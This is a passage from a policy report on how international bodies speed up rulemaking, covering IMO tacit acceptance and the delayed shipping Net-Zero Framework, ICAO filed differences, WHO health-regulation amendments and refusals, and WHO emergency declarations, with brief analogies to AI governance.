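Governments have made little use of these options. According to the *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship register, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee discussed a paper in May 2026 arguing that the code had not been substantially revised since its adoption. Many delegations supported a review, nearly 22 years after the code took effect.

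### Why most safety changes now wait for a four-year date

Governments have deliberately given up much of this procedure's speed for ordinary safety rules. According to a list on Island.is, the Icelandic government's website, SOLAS amendments took effect on twelve different dates between 2006 and 2012, and shipyards, crews and inspectors had to keep up with all of them.

In May 2014 the Maritime Safety Committee revived a lapsed practice of grouping amendments. Under IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014), they take effect together every four years, on 1 January 2020, 2024, 2028 and so on. Because SOLAS requires at least 18 months between adoption and entry into force, an amendment that misses the cut-off waits for the next date. An amendment adopted at the end of June 2018 could take effect in 18 months, while one adopted a few days later had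 to wait five and a half years. If amendments were adopted evenly through the cycle, the average wait would be three and a half years.

Amendments have been slower to take effect since the cycle began. Those from May 2014, before the cycle, took effect on 1 January 2016, about 19 months later. For a set from 2016, the committee let the objection period run until 1 July 2019 (UK government, 2020). Amendments adopted in 2019 took effect in 2024.

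The guidance allows an earlier date in exceptional circumstances, such as a serious accident or near miss that is likely to recur across much of the world's fleet and that existing rules cannot prevent, or a change in another body's rules that cannot wait. The committee seems to apply this generously. IMO's list of recent dates includes 1 July 2024 for a new SOLAS chapter on ships that carry workers to places such as offshore wind farms, which does not look like an emergency, and 1 January 2026 for a fuel-safety rule.

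Governments have other ways to shorten the wait. The dangerous goods code has its own amendment cycle, and the 2026 changes added entries for new types of battery. Governments can also choose to apply a rule before it takes effect. In June 2025 the committee adopted new rules on how harbour pilots board ships, to take effect in January 2028, and issued a circular on applying them sooner, IMO's *Voluntary Early Implementation of the Amendments to SOLAS Regulation V/23* (2025).

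Members have held back from binding rules where a technology is very new. According to LISCR, the committee adopted a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The code sets goals but does not prescribe the technical means of meeting them. Members intend it as the basis for a later binding code, and they extended the trial phase to 2030.

### The Net-Zero Framework

Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 IMO's members set a goal of net zero by or around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was meant to be the main way to reach it. The framework would amend MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution, and apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage. The limits on greenhouse gas per unit of fuel energy would tighten each year. The operator of a ship over the limits would have to use credits from cleaner ships or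 buy "remedial units" by paying into a fund under IMO. The fund would reward low-emission ships and help poorer countries, according to IMO's explanation.

The Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft in April 2025. Approval only sends a text for circulation. Members planned to adopt the draft at an extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October. If adopted, it would have entered into force 16 months later, in early 2027.

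The United States and Saudi Arabia campaigned against the Net-Zero Framework (NZF), and the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against governments that supported a global fee. On 15 October, two days before the expected vote, the United States asked the committee to switch from tacit to explicit acceptance, according to *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* in Lloyd's List.

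This mattered because, under explicit acceptance, governments that were merely slow to act would have helped the opponents. Annex VI has 108 parties. Under tacit acceptance, opponents would have needed written objections from 36 of them, or from parties with half the world's tonnage. Under explicit acceptance, 72 parties with at least half the tonnage would have had to send written acceptances, so 37 governments could have blocked the framework by doing nothing. Even if the framework had passed, it would have bound only the parties that had accepted it.

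The chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, noted that most governments that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, then passed the question to a drafting group. China, which had backed the framework on the Tuesday, appeared to favour explicit acceptance on the Wednesday. On the Friday, before any vote on adoption, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49.

An adjournment needs only a simple majority, while adoption needs two-thirds of the Annex VI parties voting. The opponents therefore never had to find 36 governments willing to object in writing. The 57 votes to adjourn were not necessarily votes against a carbon price, since some governments may only have wanted more time or feared American retaliation.

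*IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) describes the framework as largely intact after talks that ended in early September. In late November, a working group finished without an agreed text. The committee's regular meeting opened on 30 November, and the extraordinary session was due to resume on 4 December to vote on the framework. On the opening morning, IMO instead extended the regular meeting through 4 December, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

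On 4 December governments deferred the decision for a second time. Most of them still backed the core design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said members were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a decision could make later work on guidelines and certification harder. He also thinks governments make more progress in the long term when they move together, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

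They agreed on a three-page outline. It replaces the framework's two sets of emission targets with a single curve that would split in two at an unspecified later date. It also includes an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq: shipowners could invest in decarbonisation projects and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund as the framework would have required. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) quotes a delegate who doubted that anyone knew how this would work. Tonga called the text a way of "simply delaying the major fights". Tuvalu's minister Simon Kofe said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

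The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that a working group and a one-day committee session on 8 April 2027 will be followed by a full session from 11 to 14 October 2027. The adjourned session could resume the following week. If governments adopt a text then, it would enter into force in early 2029, after MARPOL's 16-month period, which matches the new target. Ships would have to comply from 1 January 2030, almost five years after the committee approved the original draft.

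### Whether a carbon price belongs in a technical procedure

Part of the American argument was that governments should have to explicitly accept the proposal before it bound them, because it was unprecedented, members were badly divided, and the costs to trade could be large. US delegates accused the supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate".

In November 2026 several delegations made a narrower legal argument, that any scheme with mandatory contributions falls outside Annex VI. MARPOL provides some basis for this. An amendment to an annex must relate to the substance of that annex, and a wholly new annex needs explicit acceptance. If a charge and an international fund amount to a new subject, tacit acceptance is the wrong procedure for them.

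Supporters replied that they had designed the framework with tacit acceptance in mind and that nobody had questioned this until two days before the vote. They also worried about the precedent for later rules. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", which was true of the 1960 SOLAS amendments. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, warned of uncertainty lasting "years or decades", during which owners would put off buying cleaner ships.

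IMO rejects the label "global carbon tax". Ships would pay only for emissions above a limit, cleaner ships could earn credits, and the money would go to a dedicated fund, not to national treasuries. Members have used Annex VI for climate rules before. According to IMO, their requirement that ships report fuel use took effect this way on 1 March 2018.

The Net-Zero Framework differs from ordinary technical rules because it would raise money and give an international body the job of distributing it. Its cost to shipowners does not set it apart, since ordinary technical rules are expensive too. Annex VI limits sulphur in ship fuel to 0.5 per cent, and to 0.1 per cent in special control areas, which forces owners to buy more expensive fuel. The same committee that could not agree on a carbon price created a very large new control area at its session before the December 2026 meeting, according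 to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Adopts World's Largest Emission Control Area and Other Issues at MPEC*.

The right to object also protects a state less than it seems to. MARPOL treats a party that declines an amendment as a non-party for that amendment, and it requires the other parties not to treat the ships of non-parties more favourably than their own. A state could therefore reject the carbon price and still have foreign ports apply it to its ships. This makes the opponents' fear of being bound against their will more reasonable, and it helps explain why they fought so hard before adoption instead of objecting afterwards.

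There is still a case against having required explicit acceptance for the framework. Opponents already had a strong safeguard in the two-thirds vote, and the record of explicit acceptance suggests that requiring it would have kept the framework from taking effect. But the dispute shows the limit of tacit acceptance, which removes the delay after governments agree and does little to resolve disagreement. Governments might treat an AI compute threshold like a sulphur limit, as a number for experts to revise, or they might see it as deciding which countries may build the strongest models and fight over it as they did over the carbon price.

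### Who enforces the rules

IMO cannot enforce its own treaties. Flag states have to inspect their ships and set the penalties, and their diligence varies. Owners can choose where to register their ships, and registers earn fees, so a strict flag state risks losing business to a lenient one. When a ship breaks a rule on the high seas, only its flag state can impose a penalty.

Port inspections make up for some of this. Inspectors normally accept a foreign ship's certificates, but if they have clear grounds to think the ship does not match its certificates, SOLAS requires them to keep it in port until it can sail safely. Regional groups of port authorities also rank flags by how often inspectors detain their ships, and inspect ships under badly ranked flags more often. Inspections work because ships have to call at ports. For AI, the equivalent of a port would be something a developer cannot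 do without, such as a supply of advanced chips or access to a large market.

IMO audits each member government only about once every seven years to see whether it is meeting its obligations, and the audits don't check individual ships. IMO has a stronger role in one field, the training and certification of seafarers. Since February 1997, governments have had to send it details of how they do this, and its Maritime Safety Committee judges whether they meet the standard.

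A rule may also enter into force long before it applies to most ships. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, its structural requirements apply only to ships built after it takes effect, and large ships last about 25 years. Some equipment rules also apply only from a later date. For example, the May 2026 amendments on lifeboat release systems enter into force in 2028 but apply only to equipment installed from 2031.

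### Aviation's filed differences

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, gives governments more freedom to depart from its rules. Under its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, an elected council of governments adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard can take effect as little as three months later unless a majority of all members disapprove. That means 97 of the 193 members must disapprove to block a standard, whereas a third is enough to block a shipping rule.

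A state that finds it impracticable to follow an ICAO standard can keep its own practice without anyone's approval. It has to notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days if the standard has been amended, and ICAO then informs the other members. The main drawback is that other states don't have to accept the aircraft and pilot certificates it issues if its requirements are less strict than ICAO's minimum.

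This makes rules quick to adopt and hard to block, but it allows more variation between countries than SOLAS does and relies on governments to report their own departures accurately. In air traffic, variation is tolerable when pilots and airlines know about it in advance. It would be less tolerable for an AI safety limit if the states that filed differences were the ones where companies trained the most powerful models.

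## WHO health regulations that bind every state that does not refuse

Like ICAO, WHO lets a government refuse a rule that the other members have adopted, but only before a deadline. WHO's members have used this procedure mainly for one text, the International Health Regulations (IHR), which set out what governments must do to detect, report and contain health threats that could cross borders.

### Articles 21 and 22 of the WHO Constitution

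The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, can adopt regulations by simple majority under Article 21 of the organisation's founding treaty. The article covers five subjects: quarantine and other procedures against the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases, standards for diagnostic procedures, standards for medicines in international trade, and the advertising and labelling of those medicines. Under Article 22, regulations come into force for all members after the Director-General gives notice of them, except members that reject them or enter reservations within the period stated in the notice.

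States cannot block a WHO health regulation by refusing it, however many do so. Each refusal exempts only the state that sends it, whereas objections from a third of the parties block an amendment to a shipping treaty for everyone. A state that refuses also faces very few consequences, because WHO has nothing like the port inspections that make shipowners want recognised papers.

The Assembly can also adopt ordinary treaties under Article 19, but these need ratification. Members chose that route for the 2025 Pandemic Agreement (Munoz Tellez, 2025, *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*).

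A government that dislikes only part of a text can enter a reservation. If a third of the other states object, the Director-General asks the government to reconsider, and the Assembly can eventually refuse the reservation by majority vote. The text then does not take effect for that state until it withdraws the reservation. By contrast, a government can reject the whole text without giving reasons, and nobody can challenge the rejection. This seems a poor incentive, because a government with one narrow complaint has an easier time rejecting everything.

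### From six diseases to any health hazard

European governments began writing treaties against cholera in the nineteenth century and later added plague and yellow fever, mostly to keep out diseases they saw as foreign. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) traces the modern rules to these conventions. In May 1951 the World Health Assembly replaced the conventions with a single text, the International Sanitary Regulations, which covered plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever.

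The Assembly dropped typhus and relapsing fever from the regulations in 1969, when it gave them their present name, and smallpox in 1981 after its eradication. The regulations then covered only three diseases, so a government that found a dangerous new one had no duty under them to report it.

In May 1995 the Assembly called for a revision, citing the growth of air travel and the changing range of health threats. Governments finished it only after SARS, a severe respiratory disease, spread internationally in 2002 and 2003. They adopted the new text on 23 May 2005, and it took effect on 15 June 2007. It covers health hazards of every kind rather than a fixed list of diseases, and it created the Director-General's power to declare an international health emergency.

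The opt-out procedure was available throughout those twelve years but did little to shorten them. For the first eight years, governments agreed that the rules were out of date but did not replace them. After SARS, they took two years to agree on a text, which took effect two years later.

### Speeding up the fast track

The 2005 text gave states 18 months from the Director-General's notice to refuse an amendment, which took effect after 24 months. The COVID-19 pandemic made this process look slow. In January 2022 the United States proposed broad changes to the regulations. Forty other members had joined its call for revisions, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

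When the Assembly met that May, members could agree only to change the timetable (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). They cut the time states have to refuse later amendments from 18 months to 10, and the wait before those amendments take effect from 24 months to 12. An entirely new set of regulations would still follow the old periods.

The shorter timetable itself had to go through the slow procedure. The Assembly adopted it on 28 May 2022, and it took effect on 31 May 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The next day, the last of its 2024 session, the Assembly adopted a second, much larger package of amendments after the talks had come close to collapse.

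Members had submitted more than 300 proposals for that package, but the final amendments were far more modest. They create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to have a national authority in charge of carrying out the regulations. They add to the list of abilities every health system must have, such as laboratory testing. They also make equity and solidarity guiding principles, set up a mechanism to coordinate funding, and create a committee of states that helps with implementation but cannot punish anyone.

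The Director-General sent the notice on 19 September 2024, and the amendments took effect exactly a year later. The table compares this with the earlier rounds. The notice dates for 2005 and 2014 follow from the 24-month rule.

| Text | Adopted | Notice sent | In force | Months from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitary Regulations | 25 May 1951 | | 1 October 1952 | 16 |
| First text under the present name | 25 July 1969 | | 1 January 1971 | 17 |
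| Rewrite after SARS | 23 May 2005 | 15 June 2005 | 15 June 2007 | 25 |
| Yellow fever certificates | 24 May 2014 | 11 July 2014 | 11 July 2016 | 26 |
| Shorter timetable | 28 May 2022 | 31 May 2022 | 31 May 2024 | 24 |
| Post-COVID package | 1 June 2024 | 19 September 2024 | 19 September 2025 | 16 |

The 2024 amendments took effect 475 days, or nearly 16 months, after adoption. The rule's 12 months run from the Director-General's notice, and he took 110 days to send it. In 2022 he had taken three days. Had he been as quick in 2024, the amendments would have taken effect in early June 2025, so the delay cancelled more than a quarter of the year that the reform was supposed to save.

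Burci attributes the wait to the laborious work of aligning the six official language versions. In a 2025 decision, the Council of the European Union also mentioned several editorial corrections to the text that WHO had circulated, and WHO was still correcting five of the language versions when the amendments took effect. This work is unsurprising for a long text that delegates finished on the last day of a meeting. But the period for refusing amendments starts only when WHO sends the notice, and the regulations set no deadline for sending it.

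The reform also looks smaller over a longer period, because it returned the wait to about what it had been in 1951 and 1969, when there were fewer members to notify. A Montreal adjustment still takes about half as long.

Bargaining took longer than any of this. About 28 months passed between the American proposals and the adoption of the package, and 44 between the proposals and entry into force. The package entered into force more than five and a half years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020. Without the 2022 change, it would have taken a year longer.

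The Director-General must circulate a proposed amendment at least four months before the Assembly that considers it. The Assembly normally meets once a year, in May, so a government that misses the January deadline will usually have to wait for the next year's meeting.

### Who refused, and who came back

No state rejected the 2005 text outright, although the United States and India entered reservations. Four states rejected the 2022 timetable, and eleven rejected the 2024 amendments. Of those eleven refusals, Burci counts seven that rested on the need for parliamentary approval and four that seem political. The political motive is partly inferred, because those four governments gave little or no explanation in their notes to WHO.

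| State | Reason given to WHO | Position in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Review of legal, institutional and budgetary effects | Refusal stood |
| Austria | Parliament had yet to approve | Refusal stood |
| Brazil | Congress had yet to approve | Refusal stood |
| Canada | Domestic treaty process unfinished | Withdrew refusal in May |
| Czech Republic | Constitutional steps unfinished | Refusal stood |
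| Germany | Legislation unfinished | Withdrew refusal in February |
| Israel | "Current circumstances" | Refusal stood |
| Italy | None | Refusal stood |
| Netherlands | Parliament had yet to approve | Refusal stood |
| Philippines | Domestic legal steps unfinished | Refusal stood |
| United States | None | Refusal stood |

The entries for states whose refusal stood are based on *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation that two WHO officials, Shideed and Barragán Montes, gave between the German and Canadian withdrawals.

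A state can withdraw a refusal at any time, and the amendments then bind it from the day WHO receives the withdrawal. Germany used a refusal to buy time. Its constitution requires parliament to pass a law before such a change can bind the country, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* (2025). The government could not get the law passed before the refusal window closed on 19 July 2025, so it sent a refusal. The lower house passed the law on 6 November and the upper house consented on 19 December, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024 der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005)* (2025).

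Burci suggests that the refusals may cast doubt on the decision to shorten the period, and the German and Canadian cases give this some support. Under the old timetable Germany would have had until 19 March 2026 to refuse. It was ready in February, so it probably would not have needed to. Canada seems to take about two years regardless of the deadline. It formally accepted the 2022 amendments almost exactly 24 months after their adoption, a week before they took effect, and it withdrew its refusal of the 2024 amendments about 23 months after their adoption.

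But the shorter timetable did not leave Germany and Canada worse off. Under the old one, the 2024 amendments would have bound no state until 19 September 2026. Instead, they bound most parties a full year before that date, Germany some seven months before it and Canada about four. The drawback was that Germany and Canada, which both supported the amendments, formally refused them and then spent a few months outside them.

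The Netherlands had refused the 2022 change and so kept the longer window of eighteen months. It still refused the 2024 package, in February 2025, explaining that it would not have parliament's approval even by March 2026. Eighteen months would therefore not have been enough for every parliament.

Some governments that refused the amendments began to carry them out anyway. Brazil told WHO that it had started discussing how to adapt its institutions in areas the executive controls, and the Philippines wrote that it was taking steps to implement the changes.

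As a milder option, governments that can accept a rule in time but cannot yet carry it out may declare which laws they still need to change and take up to 12 more months after entry into force. Eight states asked for this extra time: Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and South Africa. The declaration would not have helped Germany, whose difficulty was giving consent at all.

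The ten months were tighter for EU members because the EU's governments did not jointly invite member states to accept the amendments until 26 May 2025, eight months after the notice and less than eight weeks before the window closed. Hungary complained to WHO that this left too little time for its legislation.

### Several versions of the same rules

Because each state can refuse each set of amendments, the parties are no longer all bound by the same text. In early 2026, Shideed and Barragán Montes counted three versions among the 197 parties. The full text, with the 2014, 2022 and 2024 amendments, bound 184 states. Nine were bound by the text without the 2024 amendments, and four (Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia) by the text without the 2022 and 2024 amendments. Canada joined the first group in May, when it withdrew its refusal.

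The four states that refused the 2022 timetable stayed on the older, slower one. For Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, the 2024 package was due to take effect on 19 September 2026 unless they refused it by 19 March. A state that did not refuse in time would be bound by the 2024 changes but not the 2022 ones, creating a fourth version of the regulations.

Some of the results are merely awkward. When Switzerland and the Vatican entered reservations to the 2024 package, most states had three months to object, until November 2025, but states under the old rules had until February 2026. Other results could matter in a crisis. Burci asks what happens if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, a level of alert that the refusing states have not accepted. Those states would still have duties under the older text, which already provides for a public health emergency of international concern.

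He also expects confusion over who belongs to the new implementation committee. It is open to "all States Parties", but presumably only those that have accepted the amendment creating it can take part. If the states with the strongest doubts stay away, the committee will lack the members whose views it most needs.

This is tolerable in public health because a state that refuses the newest version still has most of the older duties, including the duty to report outbreaks. An AI rule adopted this way might have no older version, in which case a state that refused the first limit on training powerful models would have no limit. Refusal would matter most in the states where the largest developers are based.

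### The sovereignty objection and the right to refuse

The United States sent its refusal two days before the deadline. It had supported the package in May and June 2024, and the package grew partly out of its own proposals, but a new administration took office during the refusal window and ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO. Without the refusal, the amendments would have applied despite the withdrawal, according to the US health department (HHS) press release *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). A state can be a party to the regulations without being a member of WHO, and in early 2026 WHO still counted the United States as a party.

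HHS argued that the amendments would give WHO "the ability to order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures". Kennedy and Rubio presented the US refusal as keeping a promise to fight for Americans in the international system (*Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy*, 2025).

The claim about lockdowns is wrong, because WHO's emergency recommendations are only advice. Munoz Tellez notes that the amendments neither change this nor give WHO any power to enforce the regulations, and Germany's health minister, Nina Warken, told the German public much the same. But Munoz Tellez wrongly attributes the refusals mainly to concerns about sovereignty, because most of the refusing governments gave procedural reasons and several said they supported the amendments.

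A better version of the objection is that when silence counts as agreement, a minister can bind the country by doing nothing, and parliament may never vote. Ten days before the deadline, Gerhard Kaniak of Austria's far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) accused the government of taking on far-reaching obligations without any public or parliamentary debate, according to the minutes of the lower house of parliament (Nationalrat, 2025). Another member replied in the same sitting that the regulations were about protection and early warning and expressly did not involve giving up sovereignty.

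That reply addresses the fear of a "health dictatorship", which the FPÖ had also raised, but not the complaint about parliament. The government addressed that complaint eight days later by refusing the amendments. It told WHO that the refusal was preliminary and that Austria would withdraw it once parliament had approved the amendments.

Slovakia had made a related argument in 2023, when it refused the shorter timetable. Its health minister wrote that some of the proposals under negotiation would conflict with the constitution and that the country needed longer to examine the outcome. She also objected that negotiators were seeking an exemption from the rule that proposals must circulate four months in advance. Her concern seems reasonable, since the time governments have to study a text before adopting it matters more with a ten-month window.

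The 2024 package also raises a question of scope, similar to the one that opponents of the shipping carbon price raised about MARPOL. Article 21 allows regulations on procedures to prevent the international spread of disease, while the package deals with funding and with access to vaccines and treatments. Phelan and Gostin take its adoption as evidence that WHO's members read Article 21 broadly, which they welcome because it could let the Assembly respond faster in future. But a government worried about its sovereignty could take the same evidence as a sign that its silence will bind it on a growing range of subjects.

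Defenders of the procedure answer that a state can always refuse. Members expressly recognised that right when they adopted the package in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). Eleven governments used it, and none had to persuade anyone else or leave the regulations. This is stronger protection than a government has against a Montreal adjustment.

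But WHO disregards any refusal that arrives after the ten months, and the regulations let only non-members of WHO withdraw from them. A member that missed the deadline would have to persuade the Assembly to change the rule, or leave WHO and probably then the regulations too. The shorter window gives governments less time to refuse, but it does not weaken the right for those that act before the deadline.

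It is hard to see how any procedure would have satisfied the governments with political objections. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics, with 153 states in favor and the United States, Israel and Argentina against (Arete News, *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen*, 2026). These were the only three votes against (Cullinan, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, 2026), so Italy, the fourth government with apparently political objections to the health amendments, did not join them. The declaration is not binding, so the lack of a parliamentary vote or a longer deadline cannot explain the three governments' opposition.

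## WHO emergency declarations

Governments need years to change the health regulations, but under the existing ones the Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern within days. The regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. By declaring one, the Director-General warns every government at once and can then issue advice, but creates no new rules.

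### How an outbreak reaches WHO

A state must notify WHO of an event that may amount to an international emergency within 24 hours of completing its assessment. Annex 1 of the regulations gives national authorities 48 hours to assess urgent reports, so in principle WHO should hear within three days of a report reaching them. A ministry that is slow to recognise a possible emergency can take much longer without clearly breaking the rule.

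Annex 2 contains a decision chart for the assessment. Four diseases always require notification: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. For anything else, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

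A state must notify if it answers yes to two of the questions. Under the last question, a government's fear of being cut off by its neighbours oddly counts as a reason to tell them.

WHO can act on reports from sources other than the affected government, such as journalists, doctors or other states, but it must first ask that government to verify them, and the government must send an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government turns down WHO's offer of help, WHO should share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China picked up a public notice from Wuhan's health authority about pneumonia cases. WHO asked for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials supplied it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

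The Ebola epidemic of 2026 shows how much time can pass before any legal deadline matters. The first known patient, a health worker in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, fell ill on 24 April, according to WHO (2026). WHO received an alert about an unknown illness on 5 May, after four health workers had died within four days. A local laboratory found no Ebola in 20 samples because its standard test cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus, the rarer species responsible. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified it on 15 May, three weeks after the first patient fell ill. A day later, WHO was still following up with the Congolese and Ugandan authorities about their official notifications.

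### Who decides

After consulting the affected country's government, the Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency. An Emergency Committee of outside experts, whom the Director-General picks from a standing roster, advises on the decision. The Director-General must consider this advice along with information from the affected country, the Annex 2 chart, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to international traffic.

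If the affected state and the Director-General cannot agree within 48 hours on whether the event is an emergency, the question must go to the committee. The Director-General still makes the final decision, so neither the state nor the committee has a veto.

The regulations are less clear about whether the Director-General must consult the committee before declaring an emergency when the government agrees. In that case, Article 12 requires the Director-General to seek the committee's views on what to recommend, which suggests that the declaration can come first. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things to consider before declaring. Every Director-General convened the committee first until 17 May 2026, when Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the Ebola emergency without doing so. The committee's advice is not among his considerations, as listed in WHO's *Epidemic of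 Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Tedros told reporters that he had consulted both health ministers and was worried by the scale and speed of the epidemic, according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*. The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with him.

That order saves a few days at most. It probably matters more as a sign of how much the committee's role has shrunk since 2014, when WHO's leaders took months just to convene one.

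### Advice that expires, and the freedom to exceed it

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which can include screening travellers, isolating patients or keeping trade routes open. They expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time, and they may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO has nevertheless renewed its polio recommendations since 2014, which is hard to reconcile with that limit unless each renewal counts as a new declaration. In the 2026 epidemic, the Director-General issued recommendations on 22 May, 24 August and 25 November. Each of the later two sets came a day or two after the previous one had expired.

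The regulations define these recommendations as "non-binding advice". Ignoring them breaks no rule, but a state's own measures may violate Article 43.

Article 43 lets a state go beyond what WHO recommends if its measures achieve at least the same level of health protection, rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and restrict travel and intrude on people no more than reasonable alternatives would. If a measure significantly interferes with international traffic, the state must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain the health reason. Refusing entry to travellers or delaying them for more than 24 hours generally counts as significant interference. The state must also review the measure within three months.

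WHO can only ask a state to reconsider measures it finds unjustified. Article 43 does not require the state to revise or remove them, although Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) describes such a duty. Several governments wanted to tighten the article in the 2024 amendments, but they got only a provision allowing the Director-General to help the states concerned talk to each other.

WHO emergency declarations are not binding, but they have legal effects inside countries, where governments can use them to justify binding measures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments cited the WHO declaration in emergency decrees, and national courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were proportionate, according to Völkerrechtsblog.

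### Nine declarations since 2009

The Director-General has used the power nine times, most recently for Ebola in May 2026, and did not use it in 2025. The table gives the number of days from the first report of each outbreak to WHO until the declaration. Some starting dates are debatable. For COVID-19, counting from China's reply on 3 January would give 27 days instead of 30.

| Emergency | First report to WHO | Declared | Days | Committee |
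|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 | In favour at first meeting |
| Polio | No single report | 5 May 2014 | | In favour at first meeting |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Unanimous at first meeting |
| Zika and birth defects | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 | In favour at first meeting |
| Ebola, eastern DR Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | In favour at fourth meeting |
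| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Split, then in favour a week later |
| Mpox | 13 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 71 | Nine against, six in favour |
| Mpox, new strain | No single report | 14 August 2024 | | Unanimous at first meeting |
| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | Met afterwards and agreed |

The time taken to declare an emergency has varied widely, although the text of the procedure barely changed between 2009 and 2025. For outbreaks with a clear starting date, the median is 71 days, much quicker than any treaty amendment. In the 2018 Ebola outbreak, however, the Director-General took longer to declare an emergency than the parties to the Montreal Protocol usually wait for an adjustment to take effect.

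The table also leaves out outbreaks that WHO never declared emergencies. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease first identified in 2012, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never advised a declaration. That advice may well have been right, since MERS did not become a pandemic, but the omission means the table cannot show how often WHO hesitated.

### Ebola in 2014

Guinea reported Ebola to WHO in March 2014. The Emergency Committee did not meet until 6 August, by which time four countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. It then took two days to agree unanimously that the outbreak was an emergency. Nearly all of the delay therefore came before the formal procedure began.

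Internal documents that the Associated Press published in March 2015 help explain WHO's hesitation. In June 2014, WHO officials discussed a declaration but worried that it would anger the affected countries and harm their economies. One memo warned that governments could see even convening the committee as a hostile act. WHO had also been accused of exaggerating the threat of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which turned out milder than many had feared. Those accusations probably made its staff more cautious.

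In July 2015 an independent panel commissioned by WHO and led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. The effect of an earlier declaration is less certain, because the three worst-hit countries lacked treatment beds, staff and money, which a declaration does not directly supply. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

WHO declared the 2026 Ebola epidemic an emergency 12 days after the first alert, faster than for any earlier emergency with a clear starting date. By 2 December, DR Congo had recorded 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers were following up about four-fifths of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95 per cent, and the worst results came from a province in the middle of an armed conflict. No approved vaccine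 or treatment exists for this virus. The early declaration may have limited the damage, but it did not contain the outbreak.

### COVID-19 in January 2020

The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was almost evenly split. Some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because few cases had appeared outside China. They also objected that the procedure allowed only a yes or a no. Tedros did not declare an emergency. When the committee met again on 30 January, it was almost unanimously in favour, and he declared one the same day. Over that week, the number of confirmed cases rose from under 600 to more than 7,700.

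The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the episode for WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that the declaration should have come at the first meeting. It was harsher about the response that followed, calling February 2020 a lost month in which most governments waited to see what would happen instead of preparing. Many acted only in March, after Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning under the regulations.

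This suggests that the week's delay did less harm than the weak response to the declaration. A government that did little in the six weeks after 30 January would probably have done little if the declaration had come a week earlier.

### Mpox in 2022

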